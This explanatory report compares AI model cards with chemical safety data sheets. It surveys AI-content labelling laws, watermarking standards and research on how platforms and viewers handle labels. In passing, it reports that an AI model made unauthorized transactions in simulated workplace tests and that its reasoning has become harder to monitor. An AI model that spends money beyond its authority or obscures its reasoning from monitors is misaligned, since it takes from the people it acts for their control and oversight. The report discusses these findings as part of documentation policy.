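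Federal agencies can also influence disclosure as customers. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling them to obtain documents such as a model card when they buy a large language model. The guidance did not prescribe a test or a layout for the card, so two vendors can satisfy the same agency with very different documents.

Some of the laws contain thresholds, but these determine who must report. None of them sets the score at which a model becomes dangerous, or the test that would produce it. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher on disclosure than others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. But careful companies may have been more willing to sign, and the researchers scored them only months after the EU duties began.

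Standards bodies are working on a shared vocabulary for AI documentation. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the kinds of information people may need about an AI system. NIST, the US standards institute, has been preparing a "zero draft" on documenting models and datasets, a preliminary text that a formal standards committee can develop. This work could give developers common headings, as the GHS did for safety data sheets. Even if developers agreed on what a "Limitations" section covers, each could still choose its own tests for that section.

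### The label for medical software

Clinical software is the closest case of a compulsory "nutrition label" for AI. Electronic health record systems often include tools that predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Under a rule that the US health department completed in 2023, vendors of certified systems had to give users access to 31 facts about such tools from January 2025. These "source attributes" include:

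- the tool's purpose, its output and who should use it
- uses outside its intended scope, with known risks and limits
- the patients whose data the developer used, and which patients it excluded
- how the developer tested for unfairness between groups
- results on outside data, if any
- how often the developer checks and updates the tool

For some items, including outside testing, the system must alert the user if the information is missing. If the line for outside testing is blank, a hospital can see that nobody has supplied evidence that the tool works elsewhere. An ordinary model card doesn't flag missing topics, so a reader may not notice them.

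The rule doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a common group of test patients. Suppose two sepsis tools both catch 80% of cases, one in a teaching hospital's intensive care unit and the other in a rural emergency department. Hospital staff who read both lists would see the same figure but still wouldn't know which tool would do better on their own patients. The lists would help them ask sensible questions, but they would have to run both tools on their own records to compare them.

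The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, has designed a voluntary card that covers many of the same topics. It has headings such as "Uses and Directions" and "Warnings", which doctors know from drug labels, and a section for key metrics on usefulness, fairness and safety. A hospital can demand a completed card before it buys a tool, even if no law requires one.

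Voluntary model cards may matter more than the rule, because in December 2025 the health department proposed removing the rule's requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. They had been in effect for less than a year. Without them, large hospitals could still require these facts in their contracts, but small clinics have less bargaining power and fewer people to read the answers. Vendors would also have less reason to disclose that a test had not been done.

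### Is a model card a safety data sheet?

Model cards resemble the safety data sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals. Suppliers write both, mainly for professionals, and most people who use the products never see them. Both combine test results with advice on safe use. By this comparison, AI has the long document but lacks the label that should go with it and the classification that should determine the label's contents.

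The summaries that companies publish don't fill the gap. Anthropic's card opens with a four-page summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page, repeats the opening of OpenAI's card and makes seven points. Four are mainly about improvements over earlier models, and the other three cover Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI's broader monitoring for misbehaviour and the finding that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. The overview is a fair summary of the launch, but OpenAI chose the points and the wording. By contrast, a chemical supplier whose product has a lethal dose of 257 mg/kg must print the skull and "Toxic if swallowed".

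Chemical suppliers can be held to those words because governments first agreed on what "toxic" means. AI companies have only their own categories, as countries did before the GHS. Regulators in Chicago and Rotterdam drew the lines in different places, but they at least used the same measure, the lethal dose. OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet share an established measure of how much a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a network.

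One objection is that a model is less stable than a chemical. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, yet Fable blocks requests that Mythos will answer. A label based on intrinsic hazard, like those of the GHS, would be the same for both. It would accurately describe what could happen if someone stole the weights or bypassed the safeguards, but it would mislead an office worker, who can only use Fable with its safeguards on. A label based on risk would distinguish between the two models, but it would be only as reliable as the safeguards, which a company can change quickly.

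Companies also use system cards, unlike data sheets, to justify releasing a model, with evidence about monitoring, outside testing and security. This makes a card more like the file a drug company submits for approval, except that in most countries nobody has to approve it. Limiting cards to sixteen fixed headings could leave out unusual findings, such as Astra's declining monitorability, that a standard form written a few years earlier would not have covered.

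Model cards are useful even without a common classification. American employers relied on chemical data sheets for decades before OSHA adopted the GHS in 2012, and they could plan training and protection around one product without ranking it against others. A company that has already chosen Astra can likewise learn from its card that it should require human approval for purchases. In OpenAI's test in simulated workplaces, unauthorized transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3% when the model had instructions on when to ask for confirmation.

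The comparison with data sheets is most useful as a warning against designing a short label before there are agreed grades to put on it. A label designed now would have to take its grades from the companies' own policies or from tests that may be obsolete within a year. Such choices could change which model ranks first. If a label gave one score for health advice, based on the medical test, the order of Fable and Astra would depend on a penalty of 1.47 points.

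## What do the laws on labelling AI-generated content require, and where do they differ?

Laws on model documentation leave most of the tests and wording to developers, while rules for AI-generated content are more prescriptive. The EU, China, India, California and South Korea all require such content to be marked, and some of them specify the label's wording. They differ on which content needs a mark, who must add it, and whether people or only software must be able to read it.

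### Who has to act in the EU

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, providers must add a machine-readable mark to the images, video, sound and text their systems produce, and offer a way to detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes and certain texts of public interest. They cannot rely on the providers' mark to do this, because a viewer would need software to find it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who is exempt from labelling. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label its output, even if they post a deepfake on social media. The company that supplied the tool must still add a machine-readable mark to the picture. Anyone who regularly earns money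 from an activity counts as a professional, so a paid influencer would have to label a deepfake that a fan could post unlabelled.

Online platforms are not deployers when they only carry other people's content. The Commission encourages them to preserve the marks but cannot require this under Article 50. The EU's Digital Services Act separately lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure very large platforms may take against risks to society.

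Publishers need not label an AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the review. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article about a town council without a label if an editor has checked it this way. The exemption keeps someone accountable, but readers cannot conclude that a person wrote an unlabelled article.

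Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose deepfakes, but may do so in the credits or on an exhibition leaflet. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### When editing becomes manipulation

The hidden mark and the visible label have different thresholds. Providers need not add the hidden mark for standard editing or changes that leave the meaning intact. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include correcting grammar, removing dust spots or red-eye, minor cropping and blurring a face. Replacing a face requires the mark, as does adding or removing a person in a way that changes a picture's meaning.

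A deployer has to decide whether the content is a deepfake. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic image of a person who never lived can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

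Under this interpretation, the rule covers much ordinary advertising. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes a backlash against the American retailer J.Crew after shoppers noticed unlabelled AI-generated product photographs on its website. In the EU, such pictures would probably need a label if they showed realistic invented models or made the clothes look better than they are.

Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that the test for labelling should be whether AI materially changes what the content communicates. On that view, beauty filters, extended backgrounds and face swaps need finer categories than "real" and "fake". The Commission's guidelines partly follow this approach by considering context. Extending the background of a car advertisement usually needs no label, while substantially changing the background of a news photograph may need one.

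That is sensible, but it is harder to enforce than a numerical limit like those in the GHS, because two inspectors could easily disagree about the same edited photograph.

### Two hidden marks and a tool to read them

The AI Act says that marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, without naming a technique. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, fill in the details. These independent experts, whom the Commission appointed, concluded that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for images, sound and video. Companies that sign the voluntary Code must therefore use two:

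- Signed metadata is a statement in the file that AI made or changed the content. A digital signature reveals whether anyone has altered the statement.
- A watermark is part of the pixels or sound themselves.

Metadata and watermarks compensate for each other's weaknesses. Metadata is easy to read and check, but it is lost in a screenshot. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but usually only its owner's software can detect it.

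Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough there. The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies may let only verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, use the tool that detects them.

For other content, signatories must let people check for marks free of charge, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the tool is expensive to run. Where feasible, the tool must show which kind of mark it found. Signatories must delete uploaded content immediately after the check.

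Companies must test whether their marks survive cropping, compression, screenshots, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks. But the Code sets no maximum error rate. Until the field agrees on benchmarks, each company may use its own, as developers do in model cards.

Detection tools are also separate, so someone with a suspicious photograph may have to try one company's tool after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can route queries between detectors, add a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use, build a shared tool, or find an equivalent solution.

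The first draft of the Code would also have required signatories that make the underlying models to add marks, but the final version only encourages them to do so, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The firm asks who would be liable if someone stripped a deepfake of its robust mark and spread it online. The provider might have complied with the law, and the person responsible might be impossible to find.

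### Three icons and where they go

The Code includes three free icons for deployers, each containing the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated" for content made entirely with AI, and another adds "modified" for content that AI has partly changed. The third has only the letters, and deployers can add their own text or a link to more information. In user tests across several EU countries, the versions with a word were significantly clearer and easier to notice.

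Deployers may design their own label if "AI" is its main element. The Code's first draft, from December 2025, allowed interim icons with national abbreviations such as "KI" and "IA", according to Mondaq. The final Code requires "AI" unless national language law rules it out. This makes the label easier to recognize abroad, though French readers know the technology as "IA".

Viewers must be able to notice the label when they first see the content, without clicking on anything. The rules on its position depend on the medium:

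| Content | Where the disclosure goes |
|---|---|
| Image | on the picture, for example in the top right corner |
| Video | at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and after interruptions such as advertisements |
| Sound only | a short spoken notice at the start, with reminders where appropriate |
| Text | near the headline, at the top or in an opening note |

The Code requires only that the label be "clear and distinguishable", without fixing a size, colour or typeface. The EU chose a similarly general criterion for chemical labels on sales between businesses.

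### The transition and the incentive to sign

Lawmakers gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The delay didn't apply to deployers, so in September an advertising agency had to label a deepfake even if its image generator did not yet add such a mark. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August. AI-written texts on matters of public interest need a label if they are first published after that date, even if AI wrote them earlier.

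The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Signing does not prove compliance, but authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that do not sign should expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests they compare their own measures with the Code's. This arrangement resembles the WTO's treatment of Codex standards.

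### China, India, California and South Korea

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's rules. Providers must add a visible label to content that could confuse or mislead the public, including chatbot text, synthetic voices and replaced faces. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata. A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but it must make the user responsible for labelling and keep records for at least six months.

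People who post AI-generated content in China, including private users, must declare it. Platforms check the metadata for a hidden mark. They label content as AI-generated if they find the mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they detect other traces of AI. The EU's icons have no equivalent of the last two labels, which indicate uncertainty.

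A compulsory standard, GB 45438-2025, requires visible labels to contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesized". On an image, the height of the characters must be at least 5% of the length of the shorter side. Audio can carry a spoken notice or tones that spell "AI" in Morse code.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amended rules cover realistic synthetic sound, images and video that show a person or event, but not text or routine editing done in good faith. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social networks must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answers, and label the synthetic ones.

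The Indian government's draft rules of October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, or the first 10% of a sound recording. The final rules only require the label to be prominent. On a photograph of 1,200 by 800 pixels, the draft would have required a label of 96,000 pixels, such as a strip 80 pixels high across the whole width. China's standard requires characters at least 40 pixels high on the same photograph. The six Chinese characters for "generated by artificial intelligence" would cover about 9,600 pixels, or 1% of the picture.

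California's AI Transparency Act places its main duties on providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound. It must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible label. Lawmakers postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026, when the EU's rules also start. From 2027, large platforms will have to look for standard provenance data (information about a file's origin) and show users what they find.

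South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and mark the output. They may use a machine-readable mark for most output if they also notify the user, but realistic fakes need a notice that people can clearly recognize. The duties do not apply to a film studio or individual that only uses an AI product or service. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

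### One photograph under five sets of rules

Suppose someone takes a real photograph of a street protest, uses a popular online AI tool to replace one marcher's face with a politician's, and posts the result on a large social network as genuine. The rules would require:

| Regime | Company behind the tool | Person who posts the picture | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | hidden mark and a way to detect it | visible label if acting professionally, otherwise nothing | no duty under Article 50 |
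| China | visible label and metadata | declaration, even if acting privately | check for marks, then label |
| India | prominent label and, where feasible, metadata | declaration on large networks | ask, verify and label |
| California | hidden disclosure, detection tool and optional visible label | no duty under this act | from 2027, find and show provenance data |
| South Korea | notice that people can recognize | no duty under this act | no duty under this act |

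The EU requires a visible label if the person is a campaign consultant, and "AI modified" is the right icon because most of the photograph is real. If the person is a private citizen, the same picture may appear in the EU without a visible label, although it is equally misleading. China and India reduce this problem by involving the platform. California lets the user decide whether to add a visible label, and this user has good reason not to.

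The EU's exemption protects ordinary people from fines for family jokes. Holding platforms responsible also has drawbacks, because a platform that must verify uploads will sometimes label genuine photographs as AI-made, which could help a politician dismiss real evidence.

The picture's label would also differ between China and the EU. A Chinese label must say that the image is generated or synthesized, while the EU's icon says "modified". A company that publishes the picture in both markets could show both notices or design one label that satisfies both sets of rules. Building one tool for all markets is harder, because China requires a visible label by default, while California leaves that choice to the user.

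Whether a law applies depends on the type of content in some places and on company size in others. An image generator with 50,000 users must mark its output in the EU but not under California's act. The Californian and Indian rules don't cover AI-written articles, while the EU requires labels on some of them and China on more. As with the GHS building blocks, a missing label may only mean that the local law doesn't cover the content.

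### C2PA and SynthID

Companies have gone further than governments in sharing formats for hidden marks. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes an open standard for signed metadata. Google and OpenAI have since joined. Software that follows the standard handles the edited photograph in three steps:

1. It records that someone used AI to change the picture, and with which program.
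2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a certificate that identifies the signer.

Anyone can then check the signature and recalculate the hash. A match shows that the file has not changed since the program signed it. The original photograph could still be misleading, and nobody can run this check if somebody deletes the metadata.

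SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a family of watermarks for images, sound, video and text. For text, it uses a secret key to score possible next words and slightly favours the high-scoring ones as the language model writes. A detector with the key then checks whether the text contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce.

Watermarks are harder to detect reliably in short text. Suppose, as a simplification, that 50% of words score high in ordinary text and 65% do in watermarked text. A watermarked passage of 200 words would then contain about 130 high-scoring words, which ordinary text of that length would reach less than once in 50,000 passages. A watermarked sentence of 20 words would contain about 13, which an ordinary sentence of that length would reach about one time in eight. A detector that flagged such sentences would often wrongly flag human writing,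 so the Code's exemption for very short text is reasonable.

The Code doesn't name C2PA or SynthID, but it says that interoperability standards already exist for signed metadata, which favours C2PA, and not yet for watermarks. California's rule for platforms also refers to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, without choosing one.

China has its own format, a metadata field called "AIGC" with codes for the content's status, its producer and the platform that distributes it. A file can contain both this field and a C2PA record. But when a Chinese platform adds its legally required code to a photograph that is already signed, it changes the file, so the hash in the C2PA record no longer matches. Unless the platform signs the file again, a C2PA checker in Europe will report that the photograph has been altered.

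## Do labels on AI-generated content reach viewers and inform them?

A hidden mark in a file informs viewers only if the platform showing the file detects the mark and displays a label. Viewers then have to notice the label, understand it and draw the right conclusion. Each step sometimes fails, and researchers have measured some steps better than others.

### What four platforms labelled

In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026 they collected 10,722 public posts by searching for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake". They randomly sampled 500 of these posts, 125 from each platform, and judged by eye whether each was a deepfake under the European Commission's guidelines.

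Of the 400 sampled posts that came from the risk words, 43 were deepfakes, with a median of 160,000 views. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label, though with so few cases the true share for deepfakes of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged unclear or genuine had an AI label.

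An unlabelled deepfake can be legal, because the EU exempts private users and the AI Act does not oblige platforms to add labels. X's own rules do not require users to declare AI content, and Instagram's apply to video and sound but not still images.

To test detection directly, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files on 21 September and checked them a day later:

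| Platform | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube (video only) | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Two of the files, from the tool Luma, had a visible watermark but no metadata or hidden mark. Excluding these files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. All four platforms recognized the files from Google's Gemini. But TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, and X missed both from the video editor CapCut, although all four files contained C2PA metadata. In those cases, the platform failed to act on a mark the AI company had added.

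Platforms also strip marks. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's detection tools can read. Only TikTok consistently added a new mark recording its own label. If someone saves a labelled video from Instagram and posts it elsewhere, the second platform may therefore have little to detect.

Some labels are hard to find. In the full collection, 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

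### Why the audits disagree

Rijsbosch and colleagues also summarize earlier audits, including two by the research group AI Forensics, one by a researcher named Kuipers and one by Mantzarlis for the publication Indicator. Each measured something different:

| Audit | What it examined | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI content in top search results for ordinary hashtags | about half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
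| AI Forensics, August 2025 | posts by automated AI accounts on TikTok | under half |
| Kuipers, 2025 | posts with AI hashtags | 52% on YouTube Shorts, 38% on TikTok |
| Indicator, 2026 | test uploads made with Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models | about 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | deepfakes found with risk words | 33% across four platforms |

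Measured labelling rates depend strongly on which posts researchers choose. People who add an AI hashtag have already admitted using AI, so they are probably more willing to apply a label too. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found much higher labelling rates for AI content they had found through AI words than through risk words. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a label. In June 2025, AI Forensics counted an AI hashtag in the caption as a label, while the 33% figure covers only the platforms' own labels.

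Test uploads give the fairest comparison over time, because the researchers know that AI made every file. Instagram labelled 14% of Indicator's uploads and 82% of those in the September test. Its detection has probably improved, but that test used a wider range of tools and very few files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The evidence is stronger that platforms now do more of the labelling themselves. In August 2025, creators had labelled 30% of the posts by automated AI accounts on TikTok, and TikTok had labelled 1%. A year later, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, so most came from the platforms. Platform labelling matters because people who want to deceive others won't label their own posts.

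### What the EU's icon tests measured

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence on how people perceive the many labels that platforms and news organizations had introduced. The European Commission's icon tests therefore add useful evidence, as far as their results are known.

The European Commission (2026) found that icons with a word were significantly clearer and easier to notice than icons without one, though even those were easy to notice. It also tested how authentic the content seemed and whether people trusted the icon. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a broader claim from the Commission that adding text to the basic icon improved performance on all measures.

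The Commission promised to publish the findings and methods, but the full study does not seem to be public yet. Its summary gives no sample size, list of countries or effect sizes. "Significantly" suggests that the difference was probably not due to chance, but it could still be small. It is also unclear what counts as better performance on perceived authenticity, since a good label should make people doubt a deepfake but not a genuine photograph.

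The summary compares icons and does not report whether people noticed them while scrolling through a feed. Miotto and Helberger, two media researchers in the Netherlands, warned the Code's drafters that users can overlook existing warning labels for disinformation. They added that a plain "AI-generated" label may lead people to assume that AI made everything, even if it only assisted. The separate "generated" and "modified" icons address this second problem if deployers choose the right one.

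Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, showed 32 people news articles with four kinds of disclosure: a text, two timelines of the editorial process and a chatbot that answered questions. The text was the least effective at showing how people and AI had shared the work. This doesn't contradict the Commission, which compared an icon with and without a word, while Kusters and colleagues compared a text with much richer displays. But one timeline exaggerated AI's part in articles written mainly by people, and the other shifted readers' impressions towards human involvement in articles written mainly by AI.

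Some laboratory evidence suggests that labels attract attention. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), 30 people saw real and AI-made faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or unlabelled. Labelled faces drew more but shorter glances, and people did not look at them for longer overall. Wrong labels produced a stronger brain response of a kind that researchers associate with re-evaluation. But the study used AI faces that earlier raters had consistently recognized as artificial, which may have made the wrong labels unusually easy to doubt.

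### Labels about process and labels about harm

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how a picture was made, while a harm label, such as "Misleading", warns about its possible effect. Process labels are easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether the post is true. Harm labels come closer to what most viewers want to know, but they require a judgement that software can't make from metadata.

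Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of label with an American sample in December 2023, using mock Facebook posts with misleading images, and found that both reduced belief in the posts. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan ran a similar experiment in Germany in April 2025, reported in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. They showed 877 Instagram users 12 mock posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

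The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The ranges show the uncertainty:

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | "AI-generated" | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | "Manipulated" | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" | −0.27 | −0.42 to −0.13 |
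| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "Misleading" | −0.28 | −0.39 to −0.17 |

An effect of −0.27 is modest. It amounts to a drop of about 0.09 on the German study's scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic). Many people who saw a label therefore still thought the event might have happened.

The American results suggest that a harm label can be stronger, while the German ones show no difference. One likely reason is the wording. The German "Misleading" label came with a sentence saying that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups learned this. "Manipulated" is also a blunter word than "Misleading", which did less well than expected in the American study. The experiments also differed in country and date, and only the German one included genuine photographs.

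The kind of label may matter more for sharing than for belief. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), the American study found that process labels alone had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post, and that harm labels or a combination of the two better discouraged sharing misinformation. The German study measured only perceived authenticity, so it can't confirm or refute this.

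### What happens to posts without a label

People who see labels on some posts may conclude that the rest are genuine. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in 2020, after an experiment with fact-checking warnings on news headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered belief in the marked headlines by about 0.032 and raised belief in the unmarked ones by about 0.011.

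Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar effect for AI labels. Perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of a label's direct effect. The rise was 0.024 for genuine photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which was not. Much of the gain may therefore be desirable, since people became slightly more willing to believe real news pictures.

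The effect matters more when platforms miss most deepfakes. Suppose they label 14 of every 43, as in the 2026 audit, and that the German estimates apply to all of them:

average change = (14 × −0.091 + 29 × 0.019) ÷ 43 = about −0.017

Labels would still reduce belief in deepfakes on average, but by less than a fifth of the reduction from labelling all of them. If platforms labelled fewer than about 17% of deepfakes, the increase in belief in the unlabelled ones would outweigh the decrease in belief in the labelled ones. This estimate is rough because it uses the average increase for all unlabelled images, which is higher than the increase for unlabelled AI images, and because people may read less into a missing label if labels are rare.

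A larger experiment suggests that genuine photographs pose a problem too. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 mock posts, each with a picture and a claim, to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half of the pictures were AI-generated, and half of the claims paired with each kind of picture were false. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct ones, and in a third group one in three labels was wrong or missing.

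In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), labeling AI images made participants less likely to believe false claims shown with them, as intended. But participants also became less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. For example, people would be more likely to believe a false date on an old photograph of a real flood because the photograph has no AI label. Overall, the labels made participants worse at telling true claims from false ones.

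The experiment may exaggerate these side effects. The researchers told the labelled groups that the platform flagged AI images, so a missing label meant more than it does on a real platform, where two thirds of risky deepfakes may be unlabelled. They also told everyone to look for false claims, and half of the posts contained one, probably far more than in an ordinary feed. The German researchers asked about the event in the picture, while Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked about the claim in the post. A true report with an AI illustration can reasonably score badly on the first question and well on the second.

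Even so, 76% of participants who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms. Shoppers who tested the American nutrition panel also preferred formats that were not the most helpful.

One possible remedy is to mark genuine content as well. Pennycook and colleagues found that a "Verified" label on true headlines removed the unintended gain for unmarked headlines. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose C2PA metadata supports it. Such a notice would help with doubts about a picture's origin, but the old flood photograph would qualify for it too.

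### What disclosure costs an honest creator

Labels can also reduce trust. In 13 experiments summarized by LeeYouk, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Altay and Gilardi found that readers believed headlines labeled "AI-generated" less, even when the headlines were accurate, partly because readers assumed that no person had been involved.

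Unlike the image experiments, where labels are meant to make viewers doubt deepfakes, these results measure a side effect, which is that readers doubt an accurate newspaper because it declared its use of AI. That doubt also gives people a reason not to disclose. One creator interviewed for LeeYouk, who made finance posts for Instagram, had used AI to extend magazine pictures without disclosing it and feared that a label would make viewers scroll past. That stage of the study included interviews with only two creators, so the example illustrates the incentive but doesn't show how common it is.

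The evidence on more detailed labels conflicts. In one study of news articles, detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often but lowered their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they said they preferred the detail. Miotto and Helberger cite another study in which technical details, such as the name of the tool, could increase trust in AI-generated images on social media. The setting may explain the difference. Readers expect a journalist to have written an article, so a long account of AI's role may draw attention to what the journalist did not do, whereas a tool's name on a social media picture answers a question viewers already had.

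### Labelled content can still persuade

Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2025) in which labels did not necessarily make AI-written political messages less persuasive, even when participants correctly recognized that AI had written them. This is compatible with the image experiments, because a picture of an event is evidence only if the event happened, so learning that AI made it removes most of its value. An argument for a policy can be equally good whoever wrote it, and readers may see no reason to discount it.

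That explanation doesn't work for deepfake videos, which depend on appearing real. Yet Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report that these videos still influence people despite transparency warnings. Platforms may therefore need to remove the most harmful deepfakes or stop recommending them, rather than only label them. Two to four weeks after Rijsbosch and colleagues collected their posts, only four of the 75 deepfakes they had identified were gone.

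## What would a common AI disclosure contain, and who could agree on it?

A content label conveys one fact, that AI made or changed something. A label for a general-purpose model would have to condense hundreds of pages of test results into one sheet for readers whose uses range from homework to network security. Like older labels, it could show a hazard class like the one on a chemical drum, a panel of quantities like the one on packaged food, or a letter grade like the one on a refrigerator. Each form would require an agreement that developers and governments don't yet have.

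### A hazard class for hacking

A hazard label for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could closely follow the label on a chemical drum, with a pictogram for hacking, the word "Danger" and a standard sentence such as "Can break into well-protected systems with little human help". OpenAI's safety policy provides a basis for that sentence, because its "Critical" class for cybersecurity covers models that can do roughly this.

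The draft label doesn't work once Anthropic has to print one too. Its September card describes Claude Mythos 5.1's hacking ability as well above that of Claude Opus 5, which only compares it with another Anthropic product. The card's named classes, CB-1 and CB-2, are for chemical and biological weapons. If each company printed its own classes, Astra would carry a hacking warning and Mythos a weapons warning, and a buyer might conclude that Mythos can't hack.

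The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, uses a different measure. It sorts hacking tasks by the skill a person would need for them, from beginner to expert, and also tries models on simulated company networks. It does not certify models or set a score at which one becomes dangerous. The three organizations therefore measure different things:

| Organization | What it measures | Example |
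|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | what a model can do largely by itself | exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems |
| Anthropic | how much a model adds to a person's abilities | helps someone with basic technical training make a known weapon |
| UK AI Security Institute | the human skill that a task normally requires | completes a hacking task meant for an expert |

No formula converts one of these measures into another the way multiplying by 2.5 converts sodium into salt. For example, a model that fails at every attack it tries on its own might still teach a beginner a great deal.

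Governments that agreed on a common test would still have to decide how much money a model could spend during it. Suppose they chose 20 simulated networks and put a model in the top hazard class if it broke into at least 10 of them on a budget of $500 each. A model that broke into 8 at $500 each, but 14 at $1,000 each, would fall outside that class, although an attacker with slightly more money would find it very useful. Chemical regulators never had this problem, because a lethal dose doesn't depend on anyone's budget.

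The networks would also have to stay secret, or developers could train their models on them. Other countries would then have to trust the result, because only the holder of a secret test can run it, whereas any competent laboratory can repeat a published toxicity test.

A warning can also attract people who want to do harm. A criminal might well choose a model because of its hazard class for hacking, whereas few buyers choose a solvent because its label has a skull and crossbones.

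### A panel of quantities

A nutrition panel gives amounts and leaves most of the judgement to the reader, so it needs a unit but no danger threshold. The unit for the lasagna is one cup. A unit for a model would have to specify the task, the budget and the set-up, meaning the software around the model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use.

ARC-AGI-3 is a well-documented candidate for the task. It is a collection of puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on solving the games and on how many moves the model needs compared with human players. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the non-profit that runs the test, has enough detail to fill in a small panel:

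| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
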